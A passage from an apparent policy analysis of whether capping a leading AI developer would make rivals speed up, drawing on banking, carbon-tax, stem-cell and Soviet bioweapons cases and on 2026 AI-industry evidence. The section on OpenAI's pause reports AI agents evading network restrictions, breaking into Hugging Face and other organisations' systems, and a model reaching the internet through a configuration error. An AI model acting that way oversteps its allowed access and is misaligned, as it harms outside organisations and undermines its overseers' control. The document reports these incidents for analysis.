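Some of the leakage may have come from regulated banking groups shifting loans internally, rather than from rivals. Several foreign groups had both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain. In preliminary work, Aiyar and colleagues found that these groups moved loans to the branch when the subsidiary's requirement rose, and that this effect was larger than the one between unrelated banks. This is evasion by a covered company, as if Alder had moved its training runs to a foreign affiliate, so it is weak evidence of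 how Birch would respond. The leakage estimate also applies one average response to branches of very different sizes, and Aiyar and colleagues warn against treating it as definitive for other countries or later years.

Bank regulators have since agreed on a remedy in the international rules known as Basel III. When one country raises the part of its capital requirement that varies with the business cycle, regulators in other countries apply the increase to their own banks' lending in that country. Foreign banks' branches there then face nearly the same rule as local banks.

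### Carbon taxes that only some countries impose

Climate economists measure carbon leakage, the increase in emissions elsewhere when some countries regulate theirs. A carbon tax can drive factories to countries that don't have one. It also reduces demand for fuel in the countries that impose it, which lowers the world price and encourages other countries to burn more. *Carbon Leakage with International Technology Spillovers* (Gerlagh and Kuik, 2007) compared simple models of these two channels with other economists' published simulations and found that the model based on the world energy market fit them better.

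*Can a Unilateral Carbon Tax Reduce Emissions Elsewhere?* (Elliott and Fullerton, 2013) cites estimates that leakage would offset 15 to 25 percent of the reduction. They come from *computable general equilibrium* models, which simulate a whole economy and let prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. Economists run such a model with and without the tax and compare the results. The estimates are therefore predictions that depend on the model's assumptions, unlike the banking figure, which comes from records of actual loans.

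A tax in one country could also reduce emissions elsewhere. *Negative Leakage* (Fullerton, Karney and Baylis, 2011) shows how, using a model in which two sectors share a fixed stock of capital, such as machinery. A carbon tax on one sector raises the price of its product, so consumers buy more from the other sector, whose emissions rise. But the taxed sector also replaces carbon with capital, for instance by installing more efficient equipment. This leaves less capital for the untaxed sector, which shrinks.

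The balance between the two effects depends on how easily consumers and producers can switch. Under the usual simplifying assumptions for such a model, a small tax increase changes the untaxed sector's emissions by

kθ(σ − ρ)t percent.

Here t is the percentage rise in the taxed sector's carbon price, θ is carbon's share of that sector's costs, and k is that sector's share of all capital. σ measures how readily consumers switch between the two products, and ρ measures how readily the taxed sector switches from carbon to capital. Suppose k is one half, θ is 20 percent, ρ is 1 and the carbon price rises by 10 percent. The untaxed sector's emissions then rise by 0.5 percent if σ is 1.5 and fall by 0.5 percent if σ is 0.5.

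Elliott and Fullerton varied these switching rates in a much larger model with many countries and goods, and confirmed the simple model's prediction. They also note that the simple model isn't meant to be realistic and only shows that negative leakage is possible. In *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy*, Baylis, Fullerton and Karney add that a fall in both sectors' emissions isn't necessarily good, since it may only reflect that the policy has made people worse off.

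A limit on Alder's computing power could have a similar effect. Alder might hire more researchers to get better results from each chip, and if good researchers are scarce, Birch would find it harder to recruit them. But the limit would also leave more chips for Birch, as in the earlier example where Alder's unused computing power lowered the rental price. Whether Birch gains overall depends on which it needs more, chips or researchers.

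Cleaner technology can also offset leakage. Gerlagh and Kuik's *Spill or leak?* models a carbon policy that leads companies at home to invent ways of saving energy, which companies abroad can then copy. In the 2007 version, leakage turned negative at moderate levels of international spillover, meaning that emissions abroad fell.

A small efficiency gain abroad can cancel leakage if the countries without a tax are large. Suppose the countries with a tax cut their emissions by 100 tonnes, while factory moves and cheaper fuel add 20 tonnes to the 1,000 tonnes that other countries already emit. If copied technology saves the other countries 20 tonnes, or about 2 percent of their emissions, leakage falls to zero. If it saves them 30 tonnes, leakage is minus 10 percent.

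The result depends on how much new technology the policy produces and how fast that technology spreads, and both are hard to measure. Foreign factories could also produce more goods than before while emitting less. A climate regulator would consider this a success, but anyone who measured only output would conclude that the policy had pushed production abroad.

### American limits on stem-cell funding

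In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which come from early embryos and can develop into many kinds of tissue. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed. The policy didn't prohibit research on newer lines, so American scientists with private or state funding could continue, as could scientists abroad.

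Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the policy's effect from citations. They counted the later papers, in the United States and elsewhere, that cited the main stem-cell papers published before the policy. They did the same for early papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes, because that field was also new and exciting but the policy didn't affect it. The comparison helps separate the policy's effect from general trends, such as the growth of science outside the United States.

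American stem-cell research fell 35 to 40 percent short of the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Scientists at elite universities recovered almost completely, and Furman and colleagues attribute this to those scientists' success in finding other money. Americans who worked with foreign partners also had a smaller shortfall than those who didn't. These partnerships let them contribute to research in countries with looser rules.

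The study is much less informative about whether the American policy led foreign scientists to do more research. It found that American research declined relative to research elsewhere, which could happen because Americans did less, because foreign scientists did more, or both. Suppose each side would have published 100 papers without the policy. If American scientists published 62.5 and foreign scientists still published 100, the Americans would be 37.5 percent behind. They would be just as far behind if they published 80 and foreign scientists published 128. Leakage is zero in the first case and 140 percent in the second.

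It is also debatable whether the policy was a restriction. Furman and colleagues note in an earlier draft that the 2001 decision allowed the first federal funding for this research, so scientists lost money only compared with the more generous policy they might have had. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that the limits increased funding and research worldwide by prompting state governments, companies and charities to step in. If so, some of the new activity came from Americans the policy was meant to hold back.

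Furman and colleagues think scientists are most likely to get around funding limits when a field is exciting, other money is available, and most of them disagree with the reasons for the limits. All three conditions could apply to AI research. But a cap on Alder would be harder to avoid than a funding limit because it would also apply to work Alder funds itself.

### Soviet biological weapons after 1969

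On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The country destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. At about the same time, the Soviet Union decided to expand its own programme and use new genetic engineering techniques to make germs more suitable for war. A secret order of 1971 created Biopreparat, the programme's civilian arm. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but it kept developing them for about two decades. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls the result by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind in the world.

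The sequence is less clear than it looks as a case of a rival speeding up after the other side stopped. The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since about 1928, and its leaders issued a secret decree on them in August 1967, more than two years before Nixon's announcement. In it they reviewed what they saw as a large and successful American programme and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. The Soviet programme was nevertheless making little progress in the late 1960s, and according to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked for Biopreparat, the military command considered closing it.

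Zilinskas gives the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov much of the credit for reviving the Soviet biological weapons programme. Soviet biology was far behind because the government, influenced by the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, had suppressed genetics for decades. Ovchinnikov wanted the country to catch up and probably concluded that leaders would pay for modern biology only if it promised weapons. In 1970 or early 1971, he reportedly wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee to propose a large programme. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, supported the proposal. Scientists who worked in the programme said Ovchinnikov had little interest in the weapons and wanted political influence and research money.

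Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped. Soviet scientists later recalled compulsory briefings where the KGB, the security service, told them the United States was still developing biological weapons. In August 1972, Soviet officials visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and the head of the delegation complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known the Americans had stopped but may not have told decision-makers.

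American intelligence may have added to the distrust. Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, describe a covert campaign that fed Moscow false stories about a secret American one. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they say the campaign may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises their view more cautiously, saying the campaign may have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held.

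These accounts of Soviet motives rest on incomplete evidence. Soviet documents on the programme from the time are still classified, so historians rely heavily on former Biopreparat staff, who weren't senior enough to know how the top leaders reached their decisions. Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, had never read Ovchinnikov's memorandum and described it from what friends had told him. The historian Raymond Garthoff found the 1967 decree listed in an index but couldn't obtain the text. Internal papers first disclosed in David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* show Soviet leaders debating how to hide the programme, but the papers date from its final years, according to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010).

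The Soviet expansion followed American restraint, but restraint caused it only if the Soviet Union would have done less had the United States carried on. The known motives suggest otherwise. Ovchinnikov argued that the Americans would use genetic engineering for weapons, and this would have been easier to argue if they had still had an open weapons programme. Smirnov also had to overcome colleagues who thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened those colleagues' case. This evidence suggests that Soviet leaders expanded the programme partly because they feared the United States was still developing biological weapons.

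Alternatively, a few leaders may have known that the Americans had stopped and seen an advantage in being the only side with such weapons. The classified records might show whether anyone argued for this. For now, the case shows that a rival can expand a programme after the other side gives up its own, but not that it expanded for that reason.

### What carries over to AI

The cases differ from one another, and from AI, in how easily resources can move, what rivals learn from each other and whether being first brings a special reward.

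| Case | What could move or replace restricted activity | What the uncovered side could learn | Reward for being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank lending | Loans from existing branches | Very little | Small |
| Carbon taxes | Factories, fuel and capital | Ways of saving energy | Small |
| Stem cells | Private money and foreign partnerships | Published research | Scientific credit |
| Biological weapons | Mainly state funding | Western genetics | Possible military advantage |
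| Frontier AI | Customers, chips and staff | Research methods and product ideas | Large in some markets |

The banking case is most relevant to AI sales. Foreign branches could respond quickly because they already had offices, staff and money to lend. If a rule kept Alder's best model off the market, Birch could serve some of Alder's customers with a model it already had, provided it had enough computing power. Birch would expand its research more slowly, since it might need new chips, buildings and staff. The leakage estimate of one third is therefore a poor guide to how much research Birch would add, and a worse one to how much faster it would progress. Chips and researchers could also move to Birch, unless export controls or immigration rules stopped them.

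Spillovers matter in both climate policy and AI, but they work differently. A carbon tax can lead to new energy-saving technology that reduces emissions abroad, while a cap on Alder reduces the flow of new research to Birch. A safety standard is closer to the carbon tax, because Alder may have to develop safety methods that Birch can copy. But safer methods might lead developers to move faster, as they did in the earlier calculations with a compulsory safety share.

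Neither the banking nor the climate estimates include a race for a single prize. A branch that makes one more loan earns a little more, whether or not it overtakes a larger bank. In AI, a cap that brings Birch level with Alder might give Birch a chance to win most of a market, and Birch's response could be much larger than a third of Alder's cut. Stem-cell research is more similar to AI, since scientists compete to publish first, but Furman and colleagues' estimates don't separate a foreign increase from an American decline.

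The Soviet case adds a problem that hardly arises with bank loans, because regulators can count loans. If Birch suspects that Alder is continuing in secret, a cap may not persuade Birch to slow down, even if Alder complies fully. Inspections that Birch trusts could reduce the suspicion, but they would also confirm that Alder had given Birch a chance to gain on it.

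## What AI developers did when a rival was restricted

AI developers learn from one another far more quickly than banks or steelmakers do. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American research, a rule that slowed American companies would also slow the Chinese ones, even if they spent more in response. No government has yet capped the leading American developers, so nobody has directly observed how their unregulated rivals would respond. The closest evidence is measurements of how far followers trail the leaders, an 11-day pause at OpenAI in 2026, and American limits on chip exports, which restrict followers instead of leaders.

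### How far the followers trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores on many tests into a capabilities index. It reports that every model at the top of this index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Many Chinese developers release *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The table shows how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

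| Skill and source | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | Estimate of October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyberattacks (AISI) | Models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyberattacks (AISI) | Models of mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyberattacks (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
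| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |

AISI based its range for 2026 on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI warns that these results don't predict whether open-weight developers will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder.

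Lags in months are less precise than they look. Since January 2026, open-weight models have been 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index, a gap Epoch AI equates with four months. But OpenAI took more than eight months to make a similar improvement, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The gap also depends on release dates. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026, about 6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost 8 points, although Moonshot's pace had not changed. scaling01 also points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a model can catch up in coding while remaining behind in other fields.

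### What a lag shows about dependence

Nobody can tell from a steady lag how much a follower depends on the leader. In the earlier diffusion example, a follower six months behind a halted leader catches up in six months if it does all its own research. If it was getting four-fifths of its progress by copying, it takes about 12 months, because it can still copy the leader's existing work but has less left to copy as the gap closes. Both followers would have had the same lag while the leader kept going, so a measured lag of six or seven months can't confirm Gan's assumed diffusion share.

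ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely, so following saves about seven months. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Chinese developers can adopt efficiency methods that American companies have already proven, train on the same specialised data at lower cost, read about promising techniques, or benefit from espionage. The 13-to-14-month figure describes a situation that nobody has observed, since Chinese developers have always had American models to learn from.

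The best-documented channel is *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, recount Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did this with its Claude models on an industrial scale. Anthropic says it found more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It competes with all three companies, so it has an interest in presenting their progress as copied. Arbel and Tokson also note that DeepSeek's V3 model has repeatedly called itself ChatGPT, though it could have learned that from ChatGPT's answers on public websites.

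Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad capability with several times less computing power. MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, and researchers have used only about 4 billion to distill R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, into smaller models. The leading American companies have about ten times as much computing power as many Chinese ones, so distillation would make up for much of the difference but probably not all of it. Distilled models may also do better on standard tests than in general use.

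Sometimes a follower learns mainly that something is possible. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and revealed little about its methods. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson think o1 resolved the main doubt about reasoning models and led competitors to redirect their research. If so, a rule that kept the leader from trying new kinds of model might hurt followers more than one that only kept it from enlarging existing models.

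Knowledge also flows back to the leaders. Meta reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques after R1 came out. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods favours smaller developers much, because larger ones can read the same papers and hire the same people. It also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (another name for Z.ai) use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. They would be unlikely to do this if they could copy everything they needed. These experiments are better evidence that Chinese developers do substantial research of their own than any lag behind American companies is. That research could continue if American companies stopped.

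### What a computing cap would leave possible

A cap on the leader's computing power reduces spillovers only if it prevents discoveries that others would have copied. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. All concern *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. For each, Barnett estimated how many operations the original experiments took and how powerful the hardware was, then counted how many innovations fell within various caps.

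About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more operations than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. About half would also have been possible with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cap on operations would rule out different innovations than a cap on hardware. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, because researchers only had to check that the same calculation now ran more efficiently. But such a check can require a lot of hardware at once, as with ZeRO, a method of spreading training over many chips.

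Barnett concludes that computing caps alone probably wouldn't slow this kind of research dramatically. Caps could have more effect in future, because the number of operations used to develop a typical innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If hardware requirements also keep growing, the median innovation in 2028 will need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s.

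The study has large gaps, which Barnett acknowledges. It counts only experiments in published papers, so it misses failed attempts and many later tests at larger scale. Epoch AI notes that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so this omission may be serious. The study also excludes whatever OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept secret, and it gives minor and major improvements the same weight. The half that would have survived a cap may therefore account for much more or much less than half of the progress. Researchers under a cap would probably also use their computing power more carefully, which would reduce the cap's effect.

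The result suggests that a capped leader would still produce many ideas that an uncovered rival would want to copy. The cap would do more to stop the leader from building those ideas into a very large model, so the rival would have weaker outputs to distil and less evidence that the ideas work at scale.

### OpenAI's pause and its rivals' releases

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the incident and reports that Anthropic then searched its own records and found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

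In September, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to its statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found.

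OpenAI's rivals released many models in the following weeks. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts the year's main models from four American companies. The table splits that count at October 7.

| Developer | Models, January 1 to October 6 | Models, October 7 to November 18 | Models per week, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | 3 | 0.3, then 0.5 |
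| Google | 7 | 4 | 0.2, then 0.7 |
| Anthropic and Meta | 14 | 5 | 0.4, then 0.8 |

The three rivals together released models almost three times as often after the pause as before it, but this doesn't show that the pause caused them to speed up. Models take months to develop, so most of this work must have begun before the pause. OpenAI's release rate also nearly doubled, which suggests a cause that affected the whole industry. The pause didn't interrupt OpenAI's releases, since four of its 11 earlier models came out in September. The count also gives a small, cheap model the same weight as a flagship.

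Spending plans are no easier to interpret. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a news outlet, that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. By late November, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) put Anthropic's commitments at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. The two figures for Anthropic may not count the same things. Even if they do, Anthropic had an obvious reason to buy more computing power, because it had customers to serve and revenue running at $81 billion a year. Many of these commitments also run for years, so a competitor's 11-day pause is unlikely to have prompted them.

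The summer is harder still to interpret, because several companies seemed to slow down at once. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. But the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test them. A company that held back in August could have been responding to its rivals, to the prospect of vetting, or to the same security failures that worried everyone else.

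Chinese developers' gains that summer don't show a response either. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. That same week, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Axios also reports that businesses were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3 appeared, because most corporate work doesn't need the smartest system. That trend began well before OpenAI's September pause.

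A convincing study would need a comparison group. The economists who studied British banks had more than 100 changes in capital requirements to examine, and they could compare branches that competed with different regulated banks. Researchers might compare OpenAI's closest competitors with AI developers that sell to other customers, using monthly records of the computing power each devotes to research, but companies don't publish such records.

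According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI published the *perplexity* of its base models over time and proposed it as a guide for pacing AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and a base model has had only its first stage of training. If every developer published these scores, outsiders could track at least one part of research speed separately from budgets and release dates.

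### Chip export controls

American controls on chip exports have lasted much longer than any pause. They also reverse the usual roles by restricting the Chinese followers and leaving the American leaders free to respond.

Chinese developers can substitute for missing chips by smuggling them, renting computing power through the cloud, or using weaker or domestic ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice dismantled it. The case supports Gomes's argument that restrictions without a supervised alternative push activity out of sight. But the paper is advocacy, and one prosecution can't show how much of the lost supply smugglers replace.

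Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. DeepSeek trained R1 with perhaps a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for o1, although Epoch AI calls its estimate for o1 speculative. Barnett thinks the controls are unlikely to slow Chinese research on algorithms, since existing hardware is probably sufficient for it. The controls may have more effect on how large a model Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and quotes Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying it may be widening. His statement is more credible because it is awkward for his own company, though it could also help Chinese developers ask their government for support.

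It is even harder to tell how the controls affected American investment. In a Tullock contest, the favourite spends less when the underdog is held back. American companies have instead been building data centres on a scale that Epoch AI ranks above the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. This doesn't refute the model, because American companies are racing one another as well as China, and they might have spent even more against stronger Chinese competitors. The controls may also have left more chips for American buyers.

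These facts show what happened under the controls but don't establish what the controls caused. The lag figures can't establish that either, because Epoch AI's series for Chinese models starts in 2023 and so has no data from before the current controls, which date from 2022.

### If American companies slowed down

ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow its own companies without losing its lead, partly because Chinese developers are short of chips. The first of two kinds of rule it considers limits what companies may use, such as computing power or AI systems that help with research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead under such a rule, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing power loses less capability than one might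 expect. If each step took ten times as much, for example, halving a company's computing power would set it back about three-tenths of a step.

Under the second kind of rule, companies keep developing models but wait longer to release them. Suppose American companies hold each new model for an extra six months. Chinese developers then lose about six months of new models to learn from. If learning from American models saves them about that much time, the gap between the two countries may hardly change. The American lead in unreleased systems could even grow. The published lags would be misleading because they compare released models. If Chinese developers kept up their old pace, their released models would soon appear level with American ones, even though American research was as far ahead as before.

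The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models reportedly doesn't yet cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If reviews delayed closed models, some customers could switch to open ones immediately. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think the Chinese open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth, which they say wasn't true of DeepSeek's R1. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would gain all the revenue American companies lost.

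These arguments mostly concern what Chinese developers would be able to do, not whether they would choose to spend more. The shortage of chips limits how much they could increase their research effort quickly, even if American restraint gave them a strong reason to. Over a longer period, the Chinese government could pay for more domestic chips and data centres. Epoch AI sees signs of a stronger push towards advanced AI in China's latest Five-Year Plan, but that plan was made before any American cap, so it can't be a response to one.

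### What companies and officials say

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its most advanced systems. He unilaterally committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to the same step, and Elon Musk and Hassabis voiced support. This is weak evidence that OpenAI would also match a slowdown, because giving evaluators access doesn't limit a developer's speed and is much less burdensome than slowing down. The White House accord of the same month sets no limit on speed either. In December, Amodei published a second essay with proposals for legislation, according to thezvi.

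Amodei also wrote that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much democracies can slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. OpenAI's 11-day training pause had no such effect. Two months after training resumed, thezvi described the company's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. A long pause would be riskier, and the first threat would come from other US developers. Parekh gives OpenAI and Anthropic the same capability score, so if either stopped, the other would pull ahead at once, while Chinese developers would need months to catch up.

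The companies have their own interests in this debate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had committed to enormous purchases of computing power. A common slowdown would help it stay near the front, and calling for one commits it to little if nobody agrees. The claim that no company can slow down alone also gives each company a reason not to try. Executives may understand their competitors well, so their predictions deserve some weight, but nobody has tested them with a long pause.

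American officials often assume that China would keep developing AI if the United States restricted its own developers. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senators from both parties and technology lobbyists who wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws have made similar arguments. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Lobbyists for lighter regulation and companies that would have to comply with the rules have an obvious reason to make this argument.

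Most of these warnings also don't distinguish the prediction that China would carry on as before from the prediction that it would speed up. If China carried on as before, it would gain ground on the United States, but leakage would be zero. The difference might not matter to someone who fears losing the lead, but it matters a great deal to a regulator trying to reduce the total danger, because with zero leakage China would not offset any of the American slowdown.

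Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They worry that an American rush to build it could provoke China to start racing. If they're right, American restraint would hold down Chinese effort. But outsiders can easily misjudge a government's intentions, and China's could change as the technology improves.

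### The case against the race

Abiri disputes the three premises behind the political argument, which he calls the Regulation Sacrifice: that technological leads last, that safety rules slow companies down considerably, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. His objection to the second is the most relevant to Birch, because a safety standard that barely slows Alder gives Birch no real chance to get ahead. Abiri argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness.

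This argument works best for safety standards like the laws now in force. It doesn't apply to a capability cap, which is meant to hold Alder back. Evidence from environmental rules may not apply to a cap either, because those rules rarely stop a company from making a better product.

Arbel and Tokson argue that the competition isn't a race, because it has no finish line and few advantages that would keep an early leader dominant. If they are right, overtaking Alder would be worth less to Birch than it is in models with a single prize, and a cap would give Birch less reason to speed up. They also say that knowledge leaks so fast that a leader that accelerates often helps its competitors catch up. In 2017, for example, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

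Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where know-how is hard to copy. They expect AI to be different because its methods spread through papers, public access to models and staff who change jobs. But frontier AI depends on those chip-making machines, so the part of the American lead that comes from hardware may last longer than the part that comes from ideas. AI that improves itself could also turn a small lead into a large one, though Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this.

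Their examples show followers advancing after a leader advanced, but none shows a follower slowing down after a leader stopped, which would have to happen for a one-sided cap to slow both. They suggest it might happen because each country treats the other's investment as a threat and responds with more of its own, so visible restraint could calm both sides. This works only if the rival believes the restraint is real, and many Soviet officials apparently didn't believe it after 1969.
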